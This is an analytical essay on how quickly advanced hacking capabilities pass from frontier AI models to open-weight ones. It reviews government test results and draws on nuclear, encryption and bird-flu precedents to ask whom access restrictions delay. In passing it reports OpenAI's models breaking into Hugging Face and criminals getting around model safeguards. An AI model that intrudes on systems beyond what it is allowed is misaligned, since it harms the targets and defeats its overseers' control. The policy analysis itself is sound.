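A thief would not need to train a model, but would have to break into the machines that store or run it, or recruit someone with access to them, then copy a very large file without setting off an alarm and find enough chips to run the model. The known cases are leaks by people who already had access. Meta's LLaMA was posted online in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models in early 2024. The survey by Bengio and colleagues reports no confirmed theft, but this is only mildly reassuring, since an intelligence service that had stolen a model would not announce it and the victim might never notice. A theft would also not show up in measurements of the lag, because researchers can only test models they can get.

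### Weights that anyone can have, and better software around them

Independent development, cheaper training and distillation produce a second model that can do what the first one did. That model's developer then decides whether many more people can use it without supervision. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 with its security partners for two weeks, then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and pass on their copies with almost no conditions. After that, nobody needed to train a model to get GLM-5.3's capabilities. To test the earlier GLM-5.2, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on rented servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A criminal who could pay for the servers could have done the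 same.

A better harness (the software that directs a model) can also make a model more dangerous after its release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tested the same generation of models on a standard set of programming problems, using basic software and then the best available. The better software helped most in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since shrunk, though AISI could not tell whether newer models need less help or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

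Fable's example supports the idea that newer models need less help. Besides the Prague company's results with a cheaper model, Schneier mentions a group that matched Fable's performance by having several cheaper models work together. He thinks Fable differed mainly in needing neither elaborate software nor an expert user. If so, experts had much of the capability before Fable existed, and Fable made it available to more people. Better software is also the hardest channel to control, because it can improve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

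### AISI's measurement of July 2026

AISI's July study estimated the lag by comparing two new open-weight models with older closed ones. The open models were GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, made by different Chinese companies. For each, the testers looked for leading closed models with similar scores and counted the months between release dates.

One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen required only a general technical background, 25 required one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.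 DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

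Together these comparisons give the range of four to seven months. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened.

The open models were also cheaper to use. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek run was a less successful attack. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. These figures are calculated from advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models on other companies' machines, so the real costs may differ.

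AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the results on the narrow tasks because it has fewer simulated networks, and it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

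The published figures measure the lag from release dates, so they understate the time since a developer first had the capability. Anthropic, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview weeks before announcing it.

### Kimi K3, and the models that followed

Soon afterwards, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap in exploit development. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model receives the flawed program and the official repair, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. The top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker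 run any program on the victim's machine.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and about 76% for the leading American models. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Yet Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The best closed models finished it in six or seven attempts out of ten. Whether an open model had caught up with Mythos therefore depended on how reliable an attack has to be.

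The institutes called the evaluation preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run. They also switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

An open-weight developer came close to Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench in about four months. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and reported a score of 54.4%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2%, although the two scores come from different testers. By August, Anthropic had Mythos 5, which scored 78%. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws rather than exploiting them, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5.

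Anthropic's researchers agreed that the capability had spread. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic has an interest in portraying a competitor's open model as dangerous, but outsiders have found much the same. Lee (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, describes in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* how GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases that had not yet received them, at about $1,000 each.

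The latest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. On the easiest network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). With so few attempts, this difference is not evidence that the open model is better. On a harder version, only Kimi succeeded, once. Each successful attack cost about $42.

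Neither model could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. But a week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. So open models had caught up with the best models of June, but not with the newest ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the current best closed models in 2027.

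### Why an average lag may not predict the next jump

A lag in months is a reliable guide only while leaders and followers improve at similar, steady rates. If both gain five points a month on a test and the followers are 25 points behind, the lag is five months. If the leaders then gain 40 points at once and the followers continue at their old pace, the followers will need thirteen months to reach the new level, rather than the five months expected from the earlier lag.

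The followers might also speed up, depending on how the leader made the jump. Rivals need enough chips to train a much larger base model if the jump required one, but they may need only to learn that the approach works if it came from a new way of practising. AISI warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models then took three to five months to match Mythos Preview, depending on the test, about as fast as the average implied or slightly faster. This is only one case, and GLM-5.3's reliance on post-training suggests that the jump was relatively easy to follow.

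The average lag also depends on who calculates it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level with models from February 2026 on cyber and with models from December 2025 overall, so its lag was shorter on cyber. Epoch AI found the reverse. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber, while the average lag on Epoch AI's general index has been four months since January 2026. The two organisations used different tests and mostly different models. A government that wants to know how long it has should ask for the lag on the task that worries it.

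### Why the cyber figures say little about biology

AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, and there is good reason to expect biology to differ. A developer can have a model attempt millions of hacking exercises and check every result automatically. It can't check instructions for growing a virus this way, because someone has to carry them out in a laboratory. So in AISI's biology tests, graders score a model's written laboratory instructions out of ten, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. Specialists then try out a selection in a laboratory.

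Biological capabilities could spread more slowly for this reason, but they could also spread faster. Much of the danger comes from models giving expert advice to people who lack it, and a model may not need to be at the frontier to do that. AISI found that non-experts using leading models in 2025 had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. Open models a few months behind the frontier may already give much of that help.

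No published measurement establishes how quickly a dangerous capability spreads. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did, but the test recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. OpenAI's 2025 comparison of its deliberately dangerous model with existing open models is more informative, and suggests a short lag in the knowledge that such tests measure. How soon anyone could use that knowledge to make a weapon also depends on laboratory skill, equipment and materials, which people cannot get by downloading a model.

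## Have restrictions on existing dangerous technologies worked before?

People who favour restricting AI often cite nuclear weapons, which only nine states have, while opponents cite encryption, which the US government tried to keep from spreading and which is now standard on phones. Much of the difference is that nuclear weapons require scarce physical materials such as enriched uranium, whereas encryption software can be copied. But people often overestimate how much scarce material held back nuclear weapons and underestimate what the encryption controls achieved.

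### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). More than sixty years later, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear states, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them.

The main restriction on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear states and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that no nuclear material has gone missing from civilian plants, and supplier countries limit exports of sensitive equipment. India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea tested a bomb after withdrawing from it.

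Kennedy's forecast makes this record look better than it is. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the forecast to a secret memorandum in which defence secretary Robert McNamara named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of them eventually did: China, Israel, India and South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs. McNamara also expected many more states to follow as costs fell, which did not happen. But American intelligence analysts had never been so pessimistic. In their October 1964 estimate, published by the Wilson Center, they predicted no widespread proliferation over the next decade and thought only India was likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

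Fissile material was at first the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, as Milan (2025) notes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. Knowing how a bomb worked was less of an obstacle. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes how an American weapons laboratory in the 1960s asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. Building a bomb took more practical skill than physicists had expected. According to an article in The Independent, Edward Teller was warned not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

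Then enrichment became much easier. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a gas centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. These figures come from *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014). Kemp studied the history of centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

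This complicates Toner's thought experiment about a bomb that needs less uranium every year, which she says is fortunately not how nuclear technology developed. She is right about the uranium, since a simple bomb still takes tens of kilograms of it, highly enriched. But the plant needed to enrich it shrank until many developing countries could build what only a great power could once afford. If cheap technology were enough to cause proliferation, there should be far more than nine nuclear states.

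Kemp thinks most states that could have built nuclear weapons didn't want them enough to do so. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that many preferred good relations with the United States and its allies, and that norms against the weapons also mattered. In 1985, American analysts similarly concluded that the incentives to build a bomb were weaker than their predecessors had thought. The treaty and the inspections probably helped by making a secret programme riskier and reassuring each state about its neighbours.

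Skill also remained a barrier, even for states that stole designs. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from a European company and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that relying on the stolen designs slowed some of the buyers down. The plans were incomplete, and nobody had written down why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge, while countries that designed simpler machines themselves took two on average. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, American and British intelligence could also track the shipments.

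Restricting nuclear weapons therefore worked well, though not perfectly. It took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and the success may not last. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, describes the non-proliferation regime as under stress. The treaty's review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

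The political part of this success is hard to repeat with AI misuse. A government may give up a weapon to avoid losing allies and trade, which a ransomware gang doesn't have.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War the US government classified it as a munition, so exporters needed a separate licence for each customer. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so compared with a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to break and a 128-bit key about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

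In September 1998 the US government raised the limit on exported encryption keys to 56 bits. Two months earlier, a campaign group had shown that a purpose-built machine could break a 56-bit key in under three days, and by September customers wanted 128-bit keys. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could already get it. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. On average, the foreign products were as good as American ones. An industry-backed group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey, but the products were real. The German company Brokat took half of Europe's internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers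 had. Within the United States, Philip Zimmermann wrote a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export limit. MIT Press then printed its code as a book, and the government did not challenge the book's export.

Critics at the time concluded that the controls were futile. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* used that word and argued that Americans had no monopoly on the mathematics. Their conclusion is hard to dispute if the controls were meant to keep strong encryption from a determined foreign government or a competent criminal in the late 1990s.

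American export controls on encryption helped intelligence agencies even though some targets had strong encryption, because the controls kept most people from using any. The agencies intercepted enormous amounts of traffic and had to decide in a fraction of a second what to keep. As long as few people used encryption, an encrypted message stood out. Diffie and Landau opposed the policy, yet they judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It worked while most customers were military and American companies dominated the computer market, but failed once the internet created huge commercial demand, foreign companies could meet it, and volunteers around the world began writing software that no single manufacturer controlled.

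The controls also made Americans less secure. Computer companies earned more than half their revenue abroad and didn't want to maintain two versions of each product, so many sold the version with weak encryption at home too. Some software still supported this export-grade encryption after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it.

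A second reason to be careful about applying this case to AI is that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals can hide messages with it, but giving it to everyone makes theft and mass surveillance more difficult. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) credits the end of the controls with making online banking, electronic medical records and much else possible. A program that writes working attacks, however, does not protect its user until somebody repairs the flaws it finds. The encryption case is therefore poor evidence that letting an offensive capability spread will turn out equally well, though it is good evidence that governments struggle to control software with foreign suppliers and commercial demand.

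### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods and the exact mutations out of the teams' papers.

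This restriction lasted about six months. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and drafts had reached reviewers and colleagues. American officials hoped to give the full papers only to vetted scientists and health authorities, but could not set up a system in time, partly because of export-control and freedom-of-information law. After a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, the board reversed its advice in March 2012. It voted unanimously for publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by June.

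The board had no power to enforce its advice, and no government controlled both teams. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. The United States had more influence because it had funded both projects. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding new ones while it wrote rules for them. These pauses affected new research rather than access to existing results, which was the subject of the publication dispute.

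Scientists disagreed about how much the papers helped defenders. Supporters of publication said health authorities could look for the mutations in wild birds. Sceptics replied that few countries could analyse samples quickly enough, and that other mutations might have the same effect.

Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack, but that doesn't show whether the six-month delay mattered. A reader of the published methods would still need a suitable virus, a secure laboratory and years of practice with both. Those requirements probably protected the public more than the delay did, and some can still be controlled, for example by screening DNA orders.

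### Tools for breaking into software

Security experts have long had software that finds flaws automatically. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one crashes it. Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a collection of ready-made attacks on known flaws. Both kinds of tool are free to download, and criminals use them too.

Governments have mostly not restricted hacking tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen countries, added some "intrusion software" to their control list. Security companies objected that the wording could stop them from telling each other about software flaws, and in 2017 the members agreed to exempt such work.

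Fuzzers have clearly helped defenders. By 2023 a free Google service had used them to find more than 10,000 security flaws in widely used open-source programs, which their maintainers could then fix. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. Defenders often used them better than attackers because they had fuller access to the programs being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether language models call for extraordinary measures when society adapted to these earlier tools without any. They admit that the early years of internet attacks were painful, with fifteen-year-olds taking down major shopping sites.

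Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, drew on the same history when he criticised the US government's June 2026 order in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He writes that people raised the same fears about Metasploit, fuzzing and encryption, and that each time the argument for openness won "because it was the correct one". But he also writes that attackers have had the advantage since the birth of the internet, and that testers hired to break into companies succeed alarmingly often. Decades of free tools evidently did not give defenders the advantage. Defenders might have done even worse without the tools, but there is no comparable case to check this against.

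These tools also left much of the difficult work to people. A fuzzer reports that a program crashed, but an expert must then work out whether the crash is exploitable and write the attack. Metasploit requires less skill, but most of its attacks target flaws that already have a published fix. Models like Mythos Preview can also do the expert's work. Free tools may have been tolerable partly because few attackers had the necessary skill, and these models make that skill more widely available.

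Secrecy has also failed to contain dangerous technology. The US National Security Agency kept a powerful attack on Windows, called EternalBlue, for its own use. Microsoft released a security update that blocked it in March 2017, unknown hackers posted the attack online in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to disrupt organisations around the world, including British hospitals. The restriction had worked until the leak. After that, the damage depended on which organisations had installed the update, and many had not.

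### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first such attempt with a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Over the next nine months it released progressively larger versions while outside researchers tested how convincing the text was and whether extremists could adapt the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

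GPT-2 now looks harmless. Its text often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, and by 2024 a programmer could train an equivalent for less than $700. Many people remember the episode as a false alarm, and critics of later restrictions still bring it up. The fear was reasonable but early, since cheap machine-written spam arrived later, with much better models. Delaying its release did little harm and probably prevented little. The episode also showed how quickly outsiders could copy a language model once they knew it was possible, even without the original weights.

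### Which of these cases is AI most like?

| Case | Scarce physical input | Cost over time | Skill needed | Value to defenders | Could one state enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Enrichment became far cheaper | High | Mainly deterrence | No, it took most major powers |
| Encryption | None | Fell to almost nothing | Low | Very high | Yes, until foreign products caught up |
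| H5N1 papers | Virus and secure laboratory, to use them | Free once published | High | Disputed | No |
| Security tools | None | Free | Often high | High | No |
| Open-weight models | Many chips to train, few to run | Falling fast | Low and falling for software | High for software, less clear for biology | No, once published |
| Hosted models | The same, but the provider has the chips | Falling fast | The same | The same | Yes, over providers it governs |

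AI resembles nuclear weapons most closely during training, because frontier developers need scarce chips. The resemblance weakens once the model exists. Every additional bomb needs its own supply of uranium, so a state that can make one bomb a year can't arm a hundred others. Copying a trained model uses up no comparable material. A single developer can also make a model available to everyone by publishing its weights, while each of the fourteen countries with centrifuges still had to decide separately whether to make bombs.

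The economics of AI are closer to those of encryption in the late 1990s. Businesses everywhere want it, foreign companies sell good alternatives, and volunteers improve the free versions. American encryption controls had several decades before those conditions arose, but AI models have faced them from the start, so a similar policy will not succeed for forty years. It could still keep most people from using the technology, as the encryption controls did, although determined people would get it. Even that depends on the restricted product being noticeably more convenient than what is freely available.

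The bird flu papers are the better guide for biology. A model's advice, like a published method, can't be withdrawn, but following it takes materials and laboratory skill. Unlike a paper, a model can supply some of that skill by answering questions when an experiment goes wrong. The security tools are the closest match for models that find software flaws, because attackers and defenders want the same thing from them. The history of these tools supports wide access for defenders more strongly than wide access for everyone, because earlier tools still needed an expert to finish the attack.

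A company that hosts an AI model can let a hospital or a software maintainer use it without giving them a copy, which was not possible with most of these technologies. The officials who wanted to share the flu papers selectively had no working way to do so, and had to choose between publishing and withholding them. The nearest precedent is nuclear fuel, which suppliers sell to countries with reactors while keeping the enrichment plants for themselves. Most countries get what they legitimately want and have less reason to build their own plants. But a country that declines the fuel must still build centrifuges, while someone refused by an AI provider may only have to download an open-weight model.

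## Whom does a restriction actually delay?

Restricting access to an AI model changes outcomes only for people who have no other way to get the same capability, and only until they find one. If Anthropic refuses an intelligence agency access to Mythos Preview, the agency may be able to steal the weights or train a similar model, so the refusal would hardly delay it. A teenager who wants to break into a school's network may have no other way of doing it. Defenders may also lack an alternative, so a restriction can delay them instead of attackers.

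### What a model adds to what people already have

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) judge an open model by its marginal risk, which is the risk of misuse it adds beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. If a chatbot explains how a dangerous virus spreads and Wikipedia explains it equally well, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if the chatbot's answer looks alarming.

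Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for working out how much risk a model adds. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates the risk that exists without the model, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They think disagreements about open models arose partly because people were analysing different parts of the problem.

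The risk that open models add beyond existing tools varies a lot with the type of misuse. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let beginners make images that had previously required skill with Photoshop. It found little added risk for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, and nobody had shown that malicious users were successfully using open models to find flaws. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption is safe now that anyone can download GLM-5.3 and have it build complete exploits.

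The answer also depends on the point of comparison. Suppose each new model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the models already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet after ten models the risk has risen by more than 60%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore recommends that developers specify whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or the riskiest models already released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk.

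In October 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a criminal may have heard of Claude but not of a more dangerous open model, or may not know how to run one.

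A model on a public website can replace a restricted one only for users who have the hardware to run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which a government laboratory can get much more easily than a small hospital.

### Four groups, sorted by their alternatives

Security agencies usually sort attackers by skill. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put highly capable states in the top tier. The middle tier held other capable states, organised criminals and companies that sell hacking services to governments, and less-skilled hackers for hire came below them. But AI is making skill a less useful way to tell these groups apart. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic had disrupted, including a workshop where Chinese undergraduates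 produced exploits. Google's security researchers gave a similar warning the same month, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

To judge an access restriction, it is more useful to ask how soon each group could get the same capability without permission.

The most capable states have the most alternatives. They can develop their own models, steal weights, or buy access through front companies, and they may already have something as good. A poorer state may have no more options than a criminal gang.

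Organised criminals cannot train a leading model, but they can pay for resold access to a hosted one or rent servers to run an open one. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that most groups less capable than the top states would adapt commercial and open models, and that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on these models and sell the resulting tools as a service.

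Opportunists, such as petty fraudsters, bored teenagers and some political activists, have little money, skill or patience. If a model refuses to help, many of them will give up or try something less harmful. They are most likely to find a substitute if somebody else makes one that is cheap and easy to use.

Defenders vary as much as attackers do. A large software company may get on Anthropic's list, while a volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies rely on may not. Defenders also have to obey the law and their employers' rules, so they can't use stolen weights or resold accounts. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027.

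### When attackers find a substitute first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to model these differences mathematically. Commey considers how a laboratory should release a model it already has that is useful for both attack and defence. His "sophisticated adversaries" include both states and organised criminals with the means to look for substitutes, and he treats opportunists and defenders as separate groups.

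Each group has a substitution rate, λ (lambda), which is the rate at which it finds an adequate substitute while the restriction lasts. The average wait is one divided by λ, so a rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Suppose a criminal gang would wait an average of two years for a leak, one year for a distilled copy and six months for an open-weight release. The rates are 0.5, 1 and 2 per year, which add up to 3.5, so the gang's average wait for the first of these is about three and a half months. Blocking only the leak would lengthen that to four months.

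Commey then calculates how much time each group can expect to spend with the capability, counting later access for less than earlier access:

access time = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which sets how quickly the future loses importance. He uses 0.35, at which a day of access a year from now counts for about 70% of a day today. His illustrative access rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Under the restriction, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90. Both would have had 2.86 if the laboratory had released the model immediately.

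Access time rises with λ whatever the value of ρ, because whoever finds a substitute sooner has it for longer. A restriction therefore leaves sophisticated attackers with more access time than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster, which supporters of a restriction can check. At the rates above, the restriction takes 0.95 years of access from defenders and 0.77 years from attackers.

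A restriction that denies defenders access could still be worthwhile, because it denies attackers access too, and a criminal gang may do far more harm with a year of access than a defender would prevent in that time. But if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, the restriction won't slow that state down, though it may still hinder defenders. Commey concludes that the restriction is then justified only if the harm it prevents from other attackers, mainly opportunists, outweighs what defenders lose.

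Defenders sometimes find a substitute quickly. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The hosted models they tried first refused to analyse the real attack commands, so they ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. A hospital with two IT workers would probably have taken much longer to find a substitute, because it doesn't work with AI models every day as Hugging Face does.

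Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently of the others, which is often wrong. When Z.AI published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that its capabilities can help both. If most people get their substitute from open-weight releases like this one, the groups will wait about equally long, and any lead attackers have will come from private routes such as theft. This weakens the claim that restrictions mainly hold back defenders, although defenders may still be slower to put a newly released model to use.

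### Why opportunists are the strongest case for restriction

Policymakers may care less about access over many years than about a particular date, such as a year from now. By that date, some members of each group would have found a substitute anyway, and release adds nothing for them. The expected capability that immediate release adds to a group by time *t* is therefore:

added capability = q·exp(−λt)

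The letter q stands for how useful the capability is to the group, and exp(−λt) is the chance that the group still has no substitute after time t.

Commey uses two examples to show that attackers may not find substitutes quickly and that, even if they do, release can still help them more than defenders. In the first, the capability is equally useful to both sides (q = 1), and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5. After a year, release has added 0.819 to the attackers and 0.223 to the defenders, so attackers gain 3.7 times as much. In the second, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, with rates of 2 and 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to them. Release still adds slightly more to attackers, 0.677 against 0.607.

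Opportunists have a rate λ close to zero, so exp(−λt) is close to one and release gives them almost all of q. This makes them the strongest case for restriction. They have no alternative to the model, so withholding it prevents nearly everything they would have done with it, whereas withholding it from a state that would have had an equivalent within weeks prevents little. There are also many opportunists. In November 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) described the current wave of attacks by AI agents as low in sophistication but high in volume and pace.

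However, a rate close to zero is realistic only until somebody publishes a convenient substitute. Suppose opportunists wait 5.5 months on average for an open model they can use. Release then adds 83% of q after one month, 34% after six months and 11% after a year. The benefit of keeping opportunists out is therefore large at first but shrinks quickly. It shrinks faster if skilled criminals sell easy tools to everyone else, as NCSC expected them to. Opportunists' access then depends on how quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute, which the model also leaves out.

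A more basic objection is that q may be small for opportunists, because an exploit is only one part of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. It could steal files from anyone who visited a particular website, but a criminal would still have had to set up the site and get people to visit it. Lambert had earlier argued that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected attacks to increase, but thought this would be an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. He largely stood by this after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026, though he admitted he was nervous and no longer thought "fine" was the right word.

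Lambert's objection is a good reason not to assume that every teenager with an open model becomes a national threat. But a model that can also write the fake website and choose the victims would increase q, and many modest attacks can add up to a lot of damage.

### Can chosen defenders be ready in time?

A defender-first window gives selected defenders early access to a model so that the restriction doesn't delay them, and everyone else gets access when the window closes. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", but that time helps defenders only if they repair their systems before they are attacked.

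Commey gives a formula for this. Let μ (mu) be the rate at which chosen defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ (tau) the length of the window. The chance that a typical defender is protected before attackers have a substitute and before the window closes is:

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − exp(−(μ+λ)τ))

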